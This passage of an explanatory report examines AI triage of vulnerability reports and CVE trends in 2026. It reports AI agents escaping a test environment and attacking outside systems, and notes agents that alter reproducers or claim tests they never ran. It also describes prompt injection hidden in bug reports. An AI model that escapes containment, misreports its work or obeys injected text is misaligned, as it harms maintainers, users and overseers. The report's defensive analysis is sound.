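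Writing the fix also helps show whether the bug is real. Someone adding the missing length check to PicRead has to find the line where it belongs, and will notice if an earlier line already checks the length.

Fixes also need checking. Liu and colleagues found 83 proposed fixes explicitly described as AI-generated. Maintainers used 17% of them, compared with 21% of other proposed fixes. When fixes from the same quarter were compared, the odds of being used were about half as high for the AI-generated ones. Experts' patches can also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

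### Matching a report against known flaws

Most projects will never have seven researchers to check reports from strangers, but they can use a bot for some of that work, starting with checking whether someone has already reported or fixed the flaw.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting issues* tells people whose problem is new in a stable kernel to search the mailing lists for a matching report they can join. If they find none, they should install the latest release in that series and check whether the problem persists. A bot can do both for every report, including those from people who skipped the instructions.

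Running the reproducer on the latest version usually gives a clearer answer than searching existing reports, which depends on wording. If the reproducer worked on the old version and does nothing on the new one, somebody has probably fixed the flaw. When searching reports, a language model can recognise that "crash on a shortened header" and "out-of-bounds read in the length parser" may be the same problem, which a keyword search would miss. It can also mistake two well-written reports for duplicates when they discuss the same file in similar terms but describe different flaws.

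A missed duplicate wastes perhaps an hour of a maintainer's time, but if the bot wrongly matches two reports and closes the second, the project may lose its only report of a real flaw. It is therefore safer for the bot to link the two as possible duplicates and leave both open.

The bot also needs access to embargoed reports because outside finders can't search those themselves. Only the project or the platform that hosts its private reports can give it that access.

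### One cause, two different descriptions

Duplicate bug reports were a problem before language models. Syzbot, a Google service, continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports the crashes. *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu et al., 2022) covers the Syzbot bugs that developers fixed between September 2017 and November 2020. Syzbot had sorted 3.24 million crashes into 2,526 bug reports, each with its own title, or roughly 1,300 crashes per report. Even so, 47.1% of the reports duplicated at least one other.

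A crash title typically names the kind of error and the function where the kernel detected it, but both can vary for the same bug. Suppose PicRead doesn't check the length in a picture's header. One finder opens a bad file in an ordinary viewer, which crashes later, in the function that draws thumbnails. Another uses AddressSanitizer, which stops the program at the first bad read, in the function that loads the file. Their reports name different functions, include different crash logs and might suggest different fixes, although the same missing check caused both failures.

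Two reports can also have nearly identical titles and crash logs but describe separate flaws, such as two missing checks in the same function. If the maintainer fixes one flaw and the bot marks the other report as a duplicate, attackers can still exploit the unfixed flaw.

Once one report has a fix, a bot can check whether a second report is a duplicate by applying the fix and running the second report's reproducer. If the program still fails, the reports may have different causes, or the fix may be incomplete. If it no longer fails, the reports probably share a cause, though a patch sometimes only stops the reproducer from reaching a second flaw. Before there is a fix, somebody has to trace each failure to its cause and compare the causes. Models can help, but Anthropic repeated its own findings more than 1,650 times, which suggests that this is still hard to do reliably, even for a company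 with every report in its own records.

### Checking that the code exists and can be reached

curl's 2025 report about a nonexistent function would have failed a plain text search. No language model is needed for this check, and a project can run it automatically if reporters have to name the affected file and function. Liu and colleagues give another reason to require this. Among decided reports that didn't adequately name the affected component, only 36% were valid. After adjustment for the project, the quarter and the rest of the report's contents, their odds of being valid were about a third lower than those of other reports.

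Showing that an attacker can reach the code takes more work. Liu and colleagues give the example of a report that a program will crash if a certain value is missing. Before investigating further, a maintainer or bot should check whether any supported call can pass a missing value to the line that would crash. A model can trace the calls back through dozens of files much faster than a person, and it can run overnight.

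The model can also miss a route, because some calls only happen in a particular configuration or on a particular machine. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), who study false-positive bug reports about the Linux kernel, describe the kernel as huge, constantly changing, closely tied to hardware, and full of tasks that run at the same time. In such code, the model's failure to find a route is weak evidence that none exists. A route that it does find is better evidence, because a maintainer can follow it step by step and check whether it is right.

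Lbath and colleagues define this kind of validation as both confirming real candidates and rejecting false ones. A bot that rejected everything would remove every false report but confirm no real ones. If a vendor publishes only the number of false reports its tool removed, maintainers can't tell how well the tool confirms real ones.

### Comparing the claim with the project's rules

A report may describe a reachable "bug" that is actually behaviour the project promised. Among the rejected AI-involved reports in the study by Liu and colleagues, 25.38% described expected behaviour and 22.54% were out of scope. Some reports fell into both groups, so the combined share was between a quarter and just under half. Comparing the reports with the project's documentation and threat model could have caught many of them.

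Models are well suited to checking reports against documentation. They can read a long manual for each report and quote the sentence that settles the matter, and a maintainer can check the quotation quickly. They do worse when the verdict depends on unwritten rules or on how people use the software, as curl found with OSS Scanner.

A good example is a report sent to QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. It concerned migration, in which a running virtual machine moves from one computer to another. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes the report as nearly 4,000 words long, with a custom test program. After reading for a while, he worked out that the receiving program can shut down if someone tampers with the data on the way. He couldn't tell whether that was critical, and expected that an expert on migration would have to look at it.

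A bot could have reduced the 4,000 words to that one sentence, but it could have decided the case only if QEMU had written down whether it trusts the connection between the two computers. A short threat model therefore helps the bot, the reporters and the maintainers. Longer instructions aren't always better, though. *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026) reports this finding from GitHub Security Lab, which uses AI to look for flaws in logins and permissions. A researcher checks every report before the lab sends it out.

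### Running the reproducer

A reproducer is a program or file from a stranger, so the project should run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private reports and has no open connection to the internet. An agent can build the right version of the software, run the reproducer and save the output. It can also repeat the test on older versions to find when the flaw appeared. A maintainer could do the same, but setting up an unfamiliar configuration may take longer than running the test.

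Isolation has to contain the agent as well as the reproducer. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment and then attacked several outside systems. A triage agent has a much narrower task, but it works with the kind of vulnerabilities that can let an agent escape.

If an AI agent reproduces a reported failure, that is strong evidence that something fails. An unsuccessful attempt is weaker evidence against the report, because the agent may have chosen the wrong version or left out an option, and some kernel bugs appear only when two tasks happen to overlap. Rejected AI-involved reports were 3.65 percentage points more likely than other rejected reports to describe a failure that maintainers couldn't reproduce, and some of those bugs may have been real. A bot that can't reproduce a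 failure should ask the reporter for details before anyone rejects the report.

An agent may also change the test until it produces a crash, for instance by calling an internal function directly. The maintainer then has a working reproducer for a different problem from the one reported. The agent should therefore keep the original reproducer and show every change it made.

### Proposing a severity and leaving a record

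AI triage is currently weakest at judging severity. Claude rated far more of Anthropic's published findings as high or critical than the maintainers did, and a second model that reads the same alarming description may well agree with the first. A working demonstration is more convincing than a model's rating. FORGE Lab supported its kernel reports with eight demonstrations of an ordinary user gaining full control of a machine. Few projects could do this for every report, and a leaked demonstration is dangerous.

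A proposed severity is still useful for deciding which report to read first. A maintainer will get to a serious flaw late if the bot wrongly ranks it thirtieth, but will never see it if the bot discards all the reports it rates low.

Liu and colleagues also recommend that bots leave a record that another person can check. It should list the exact version of the code, the lines the bot examined, the commands it ran, the test results and the questions that remain open. If a bot attributes a bug to a recent change, for example, a maintainer can check that the bot ran the same input on the code before and after the change, and that the resulting failure matched the one reported.

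The commands and results should come straight from the system's logs, since a model can describe a test it never ran. The record also has to be short, because Bennée points out that people get tired after hours of reading plausible text, and a ten-page analysis attached to a ten-page report would make that worse.

Little research has measured how well these steps work together in practice. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed ways of coping with AI-found vulnerabilities and found the best support for established secure design practices and the least evidence for measures that rely on language models.

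### What a filter saves and what it loses

An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 16 describe real vulnerabilities, about the same share as at curl in April 2026. A filter keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. The number left to read is

$$0.9 \times 16 + 0.2 \times 84 = 14.4 + 16.8 \approx 31$$

Of the 31 reports that pass the filter, 46% describe real vulnerabilities. The filter rejects the other 69, including an average of 1.6 that describe real vulnerabilities.

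If each report takes 30 to 60 minutes, as it does for the ImageMagick maintainer, the project saves 34 to 69 hours, or 21 to 43 hours for each real flaw it loses. That may be a good trade if the lost flaws are minor and a very bad one if even one lets attackers take over servers.

But an overloaded project also misses flaws without a filter. If the maintainers only have time for 31 reports and pick them at random, they will find about five of the 16 real flaws, compared with about 14 if they use the filter. The 1.6 flaws the filter misses are a new loss for a team that can read every report, but a team that can't keep up will probably miss fewer flaws with the filter than without it.

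Adding a second filter with the same error rates makes the reading list shorter still.

| Illustration | Reports to read | Share that are real | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 16% | 0 |
| One filter | 31 | 46% | 1.6 |
| Two independent filters | 16 | 79% | 3.0 |

The last row assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. Two models trained on much the same text probably make similar mistakes, so the second would remove fewer of the false reports that the first let through.

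The real flaws that an AI filter wrongly rejects are unlikely to be a random selection. The filter will more often reject a permissions flaw that causes no crash, or a report written in poor English with no test. If a flaw is easy to find, someone else will probably report it, though the filter may reject it again. The most worrying loss is a flaw that only one person has found and described badly.

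The filter also needs a way to handle real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, which made up about 43% of reports to curl in 2026. With 43 such reports in the example, the filter would discard about 34. Moving the discarded reports to the public bug tracker would keep the bugs from being lost, but it would also publish any vulnerability the filter had misjudged, so a person should check each report first.

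A small project will struggle to find out how many real flaws its filter wrongly rejects. If the maintainers read every tenth rejected report, they check about seven per batch and find a real flaw roughly once in six batches. They could instead test the filter on old reports with known verdicts, and curl's published reports would be a good source. But a model may have been trained on those reports and the maintainers' answers, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

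### Cost

Sorting one report is a much smaller job than searching a whole project, because a triage bot has a specific claim to check and usually a file to start with. During DARPA's contest, Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) with one OpenAI model, according to Microsoft's *From research to reality*.

A project could sort reports by using a small model for the easy checks and a larger one for cases the small model can't settle. Microsoft says in *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* that the small model of that name handles up to 90% of MDASH's tasks and leaves only the hardest to the largest models, with comparable performance at half the cost. This approach saves money only if the small model correctly identifies the hard cases.

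Even a modest bill is a problem for volunteers, because the hours they save don't bring in money to pay it. Someone who sends hundreds of reports could also run up the bill. Companies that host open-source code can better afford it. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub announced another $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding for its security fund, and said it is working on its private reporting system to reduce the burden of low-quality reports. If the platform did the first checks, thousands of projects wouldn't each have to build a bot.

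### Instructions hidden in reports, and secrets that leave the project

A triage bot reads text from strangers, and language models can't reliably separate text they should examine from instructions they should follow. A dishonest sender could use a hidden sentence in a report or attached file to instruct the model to confirm the flaw or call it critical. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

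The harm a hidden instruction in a bug report can do depends on what the bot is able to do. If the bot can only add a label, it might add the wrong one, which a maintainer will probably notice on reading the report. The danger is much greater if the bot can read other people's private reports and post public comments, because a hidden instruction might then make it reveal a flaw that is still under embargo. Projects can limit this risk by letting the bot see one report at a time and requiring a person to approve anything it publishes, closes or sends elsewhere.

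Secrets can also leak without any trick, as when a maintainer pastes an embargoed report into an outside chatbot. This gives the details to a company that the reporter did not agree to tell, and that company may store them for some time.

Such leaks may matter more than they used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, so embargoes protect users less and projects need to patch and release faster. A leaked report reveals far more than those clues, especially if it includes a reproducer.

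A project can avoid sending private reports to another company by running an open-weight model on its own machines, if it has suitable hardware and somebody to maintain it. It could also use a tool from the platform that already stores the reports. Getting more human help also means showing the reports to more people. In June 2026, QEMU stopped using a security email address handled by one volunteer and moved to confidential entries in its bug tracker. The work is now easier to share, but more people can see each report.

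### How much maintainers use AI already

AI use among maintainers is growing quickly from a very low level. Liu and colleagues examined 224,979 replies to bug reports from maintainers and other contributors on GitHub. The share written by an AI bot, or by someone who acknowledged using AI, rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 0.31% in 2025 and 3.40% between January and September 2026. In August 2026 it reached 6.88%. The true share is probably higher, because replies from people who used AI without mentioning it aren't included.

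Bots wrote about two-thirds of the AI-involved replies. Five projects accounted for 63.6% of them in 2026, so the increase comes mostly from a few projects that use bots heavily. In the typical project, AI still plays a small part in public discussion of bugs.

Triage made up 12.10% of maintainers' AI-involved actions, validation made up 55.92%, and suggesting fixes and reviewing patches made up the remaining 31.98%. The study counts only asking for information and checking for duplicates as triage, and counts code investigation and running reproducers as validation. Most of the sorting steps above fall under validation, so the triage share alone undercounts maintainers' use of AI for early checks.

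AI was involved in 0.65% of requests for information, less than half its share of most other actions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can start analyzing code with material it already has, but only the reporter knows what happened on their computer. A bot could still ask routine questions, such as which version the reporter used, so that maintainers don't have to type them.

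Maintainers also used AI more often when the reporter had used it. The share of reports that got a reply from a person using AI was 1.58 percentage points higher for AI-assisted reports than for comparable reports made without AI. If both sides use similar models, the maintainer's model may miss a mistake for the same reason the reporter's model made it. Running the reproducer is a better check than having another model assess the report, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the report sounds.

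### Simple rules, and who makes the decision

Some of the most useful sorting requires no AI. Liu and colleagues advise projects to make reporters first describe the failure they saw, then put any AI-generated diagnosis or fix in a separate section. A maintainer can then read the observed facts and stop if they don't amount to a bug. Projects should also judge reports on their technical content, whether or not AI was involved, and require a human contact for automated submissions.

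In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), who sits on the steering council of the web framework Django, suggests blunter measures: limiting who may open issues, closing the tracker at weekends, and automatically closing submissions that ignore the project's guidelines. Wiles says the closing message should be very kind and explain exactly what the sender must change. Django uses automatic closing for proposed code changes, and Wiles says it works surprisingly well.

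Vulnerability reports need more caution than code changes, which can wait until their authors fix the formatting and resubmit. A badly formatted report may describe a flaw that already puts users at risk, and its sender may never come back. A bot can reasonably ask for the missing details and move the report down the queue, but a maintainer should at least read the summary before anybody closes it.

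Maintainers remain responsible for what happens to a report, whatever tool they use. They, not the model, must answer a reporter's appeal or explain to users why the project ignored a warning. GitHub and Microsoft had people check every finding they sent out, though they risked only their own credibility with six projects. A maintainer who lets a bot reject reports that no person has read takes a larger risk on behalf of everyone who uses the software.

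Even so, no volunteer team can promise to read every report. One person opened 120 seemingly valid QEMU issues within a few minutes. At 30 to 60 minutes each, they would take 60 to 120 hours to read. Bennée describes debates in the project about how much effort such reports deserve, since some might describe real flaws. The project could fairly send back a batch like that and ask for the three worst problems first, each with a tested reproducer. The reporter can then spend the first few hours working out which reports matter.

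## What public vulnerability records show

A report that leads to a fix usually leaves a public trace, such as a CVE record, an advisory or a date in a bug tracker. Lbath and colleagues used these traces to compare 2026 with the previous decade.

The team's main source was the CVE List, which by 31 October 2026 held 304,028 records published since 2018. Each record normally lists the affected product and the type of flaw, and some also list the finder. To measure how long fixes take, the team used Chrome's public bug tracker and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software vendors and publishes the dates of each report and fix. For data on attacks, the team used a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it.

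### More records, and more severe ones

There were 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. January accounted for 4,302 of the 2026 records and October for 16,949, almost four times as many. Six of the organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, account for two thirds of the increase.

Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties rose 1.6-fold. In the preceding years, third-party records had grown faster. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far, since they always had access to the source.

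The share of records rated critical or high, meaning a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. The rise remains when the mix of organisations issuing the records is held at its 2025 level. On that basis, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. It was already rising by four points a year, so that trend alone would have brought it to about 50% in 2026.

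AI tools tend to overrate severity, as curl's maintainers found. Records that credit an AI system are rated critical or high about as often as other records from the same issuers. This suggests that issuers aren't copying inflated ratings, but the evidence is weak because AI probably helped find many of the other flaws too.

Among records where the age of the code is known, critical or high-severity flaws at least ten years old also appeared more often, at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate between July and October 2026. Most of that increase follows the rise in records overall, but the share of old flaws among the dated records also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of the others, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for software in general.

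*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counts 8,283 fixes with a CVE record in the kernel's history for the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 3,000 a year before. The median age of the flaws rose from a little over three years to 4.9, and the share older than ten years rose from about 16% to 25%. The typical fix was still about seven lines long.

### How much of the increase is due to AI?

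268 records from 2025 credit an AI system with finding the flaw, compared with 2,290 from January to October 2026. These records made up 2.4 to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026 and account for only about 4% of the increase.

That is a lower bound, because most records name no tool and only 43% of 2026 records name any finder. Even a company that publicises its AI searches can be hard to identify from the credits. In an early count, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited its researchers and one named Project Glasswing.

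The true share could be far higher. Catanzaro (2026) writes in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* that the overwhelming majority of vulnerability reports are now AI-generated. He develops GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, and sees many such reports. But an AI-generated report can describe a flaw that a person found, so his observation doesn't give the share of flaws that AI discovered.

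Lbath and colleagues also cite Catanzaro for the view that AI is not the only cause of the surge. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks growing interest in bug-hunting may explain part of the jump it found in June 2026, when 21 large software organisations disclosed over 3.5 times as many high and critical flaws as in their previous record month. More people are certainly taking part, as CVE records credited 10,326 different finders between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams with no earlier credit. This cause is hard to separate from AI, since many of the newcomers may have started because AI tools made it easy.

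The number of CVE records also depends on when projects choose to assign them. Since 2024, the Linux kernel developers have assigned a CVE number to every fix with a plausible security consequence, which many projects don't do. A rise in CVE records could therefore mean that projects are recording more of the flaws they would have fixed anyway.

Beale's figures make this unlikely as the main explanation for the kernel. Developers mark some fixes for inclusion in older, stable versions, whether or not they have a CVE number, and these fixes rose 3.4-fold. Beale, who had AI models do the data analysis, also compares the number of fixes that older code received with the number expected for its age:

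$$M = \frac{\text{fixes received}}{\text{fixes expected at the rates of 2018 to 2025}}$$

For code more than six months old, $M$ rose from 1.16 in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.52, 2.50 and 3.89 in the first three quarters of 2026. Adjusting for more complete recording lowers the last figure to about three. The total number of changes to the kernel stayed roughly constant, so a general increase in development does not explain the rise. TechSpot (2026) reports that AI code reviewers and language models caught most of the flaws in recent kernel releases.

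The best test of AI's part in the increase comes from a comparison of firms. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compares 13 organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not obtain it. Let $N_{it}$ be the number of flaws that firm $i$ disclosed in month $t$. The model is

$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta \cdot \text{Access}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

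Here $\alpha_i$ allows for lasting differences between firms, $\delta_t$ for changes that affect all of them in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for random variation. $\text{Access}_{it}$ is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures how much more disclosures grew at the firms with access. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.784. Since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The same regression with a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

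The number of flaws that the firms' own teams found rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, as one would expect if Mythos was finding them. But reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, tripled, so some of the firms' increase must have other causes. The outsiders could, however, use weaker AI tools.

Anthropic chose the firms, and they might have pulled ahead of the Chinese firms even without Mythos. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the estimated increase is only about 40% and is less certain, but that comparison ends in May, after at most two months of access. Mosk measures the effect of Mythos compared with other AI tools, so the effect of AI as a whole could be larger. Most of the 13 firms are large companies with paid security teams, and the effect on volunteer projects may have been different.

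### Fixes take as long as before

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Among the flaws vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has the highest median in the series, at 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixes.

Chrome has become slightly faster at handling outside reports. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Mosk also found no slowdown at the firms with access to Mythos. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

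These medians leave out unfixed flaws, which have no fixing time. Suppose a project receives 100 reports one year and fixes 90 of them in a median of 100 days. The next year it receives 1,000 reports and again fixes 90, at the same speed. The median is still 100 days, but 910 of the flaws reported that year remain unfixed, up from 10 the year before. The 120-day deadline may also help keep the median steady if vendors plan their work around it.

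Published advisories have a similar bias. Projects usually wait for a fix before they publish, so recent advisories alone make it look as if maintainers fix nearly everything. *X.js* (2026), a collection of known flaws in Node.js packages, found that only 6% of advisories from 2026 had no recorded patch, compared with 70% of those up to 2018.

According to Anthropic's counts, the company had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May 2026, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. The number without a patch roughly tripled over that period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports.

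### Attacks come no sooner

Since 2022, CISA has listed exploited flaws a median of 2 to 5 days after their CVE records appeared, depending on the year, counting only flaws it listed within 90 days. The share of these flaws on the list by the day the record appeared ranged from 24% to 30%, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026 than in earlier years, a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days between 2020 and 2025.

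*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) puts the median time to exploitation at around 550 days for flaws published from 2019 to 2021 and at 3 to 11 days for those from 2024 to 2026. Because its data end on 1 July 2026, recent flaws would seem to be exploited faster even if attackers behaved exactly as before. A flaw published in June 2026 could count only if somebody exploited it within a month, while attackers had at least four and a half years to exploit one from 2021. Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every flaw the same 90 days.

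The security company Mandiant measures the time from a patch to the first observed attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. For 2025, Mandiant estimates minus 7 days, meaning the first attack came an average of a week before the patch. Attackers may well have become faster over the decade, but most of that change came too early for AI bug-finding to explain it.

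Mosk's results suggest that the additional disclosures did not help attackers much. Before the firms had access to Mythos, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws the firms disclosed within a month. With access, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. It fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was known to be attacking, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers might have exploited some of these later if the firms hadn't found them, but the records can't show that.

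All of these figures depend on someone noticing an attack. They also start from disclosure or the patch, so they provide little information about users who install updates months late.

### Which reports get fixed

The next table shows the share of each programme's reports that had led to a fix. Most of the figures come from Lbath and colleagues. Project Zero, OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are included for comparison as older programmes that did not rely on language models.

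| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | October 2026 |
| Project Zero, reports from 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% | February 2022 |
| OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days, 2021 study |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% | February 2026 |
| syzbot | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | November 2026 |
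| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | November 2026 |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | June 2025 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | November 2026 |

Anthropic's own dashboard divides its reports slightly differently between the two groups, but the total is the same.

Programmes that sent a few carefully chosen reports had a much larger share of them fixed than programmes that sent thousands. In Anthropic's two rows, the share fixed was five times as high for reviewed reports as for unreviewed ones. This doesn't show that checking a report makes it more likely to be fixed, because Anthropic gives its reviewers the findings rated high and critical first, and maintainers would probably fix those sooner anyway. The unreviewed reports may also include false ones, which need no fix.

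The fix share also depends on how old the reports are. The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot allow 90 days for each report to be fixed, while those for most of the other programmes include every report sent by a certain date, however recent. If maintainers fixed every bug exactly 60 days after it was reported, a programme that had sent half its reports in the 60 days before the cutoff would show a fix share of 50%.

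The targets also differ. Syzbot's reports all concern the Linux kernel, while OSS-Fuzz covers many projects whose maintainers want the service. Patch the Planet covers about 70 projects, but Scapy, a tool for building and reading network traffic, dominates its public list of issues. Many of those issues are rated medium or low, including some in which code merely slows down on long inputs. Trail of Bits, which runs the searches with OpenAI, also counts reports closed during triage.

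Syzbot shows that low fix rates did not start with AI. OSS-Fuzz shows that maintainers can fix most of a very large number of automated reports when the service is part of their normal work.

Figures from Trail of Bits suggest that most of the backlog was issues without patches, rather than finished patches waiting for maintainers to accept them. In a slightly earlier count, Patch the Planet had reported 2,055 issues. Of these, 679 had patches, and projects had accepted 472 of those patches, or 70%. The other 1,376 issues had no patch. The engineers may have started with the easiest fixes, so projects might accept a smaller share of patches for the remaining issues.

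### Will the flaws run out?

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once the new tools have searched all the existing code. That depends on whether vulnerabilities are, in Bruce Schneier's terms, sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left for attackers, but if they are plentiful, attackers will still find others even after defenders fix thousands.

A small model with invented numbers shows what each side has to assume. Let $S_t$ be the number of flaws in existing code that current tools could find at the start of year $t$, $f$ the share they find each year, and $n$ the number that developers add. Then

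$$S_{t+1} = (1 - f)\,S_t + n$$

Suppose there are 10,000 such flaws. Each year, developers add 500 and people find 5%, which is also 500. If better tools raise the share to 30%, people find 3,000 flaws in the first year, 2,250 in the second and about 1,100 in the fifth. Discoveries eventually return to 500 a year, the rate at which developers add flaws. But if a new model in the third year can find 10,000 flaws that earlier tools could not, discoveries surge again.

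The argument that the surge in discoveries will end therefore assumes that the tools will stop revealing new kinds of flaw, or at least reveal them more slowly. For discoveries to settle below their old level, developers also have to add fewer flaws. A commenter in LWN's *Significant raise of reports* (2026) makes this second point about the kernel, saying that the reports can amount to clearing a backlog only if new code gets the same scrutiny before developers merge it. The commenter mentions an attempt to require checks by Sashiko, an AI reviewer, for changes to the kernel's memory management.

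Some evidence suggests that new kernel code has fewer flaws than before. Beale finds that fixes made between May and September 2026 needed a further fix within a month about half as often as those made in 2025. Better checks before merging could explain the drop, but developers busy with old flaws might also be taking longer to notice new ones.

The number of CVE records was still rising in October. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Approaching zero bugs?* that curl's bug fixes had not started to decline and that he did not think the project was close to zero bugs. He acknowledged that one project was weak evidence and that the rate might rise before it falls. Rising counts are consistent with the surge either continuing or ending, because the model that predicts an end also predicts a sharp rise when the tools improve.

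Older research doesn't settle whether mature software runs out of vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Rescorla that found no clear depletion in mature software, and a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Twenty years later, Claude Mythos Preview still produced several dozen findings in OpenBSD, so a decline under one search method can end when a better method arrives.

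Fixes also introduce flaws. Beale estimates that if the recent rate continued, each kernel fix would lead to about 0.17 further fixes over five years, nearly twice the historical figure. If those fixes need further ones at the same rate, the total for each original fix is

$$1 + 0.17 + 0.17^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.17} \approx 1.2$$

That is 20% more work than the original fixes alone, which is a real burden but wouldn't keep the surge going by itself. The surge would sustain itself only if each fix led to at least one more fix on average.

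Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that projects should stop relying on individual fixes. Many flaws have the same cause, and a project can often remove that cause everywhere at once. Gaynor describes an old program in which every database query let an attacker insert commands. The developers wrote one safe function for queries, moved all the existing queries to it and banned any other method. That removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept them from coming back. In the model, removing a shared cause reduces both $S$ and $n$.

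To make time for such changes, Gaynor suggests that overloaded maintainers accept slightly slower fixes for individual flaws in the meantime. Changes of this kind have worked at Google, where memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. They would help some projects less, including curl, where a memory-safe language would probably have prevented few of the vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026.

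Developers are now fixing about 3,000 kernel flaws with CVE records each quarter, compared with 750 before 2026. Beale says there are "certainly plenty more to find" and that the data do not yet allow even a rough estimate of the total. He expects the trend to become clearer within six to nine months.
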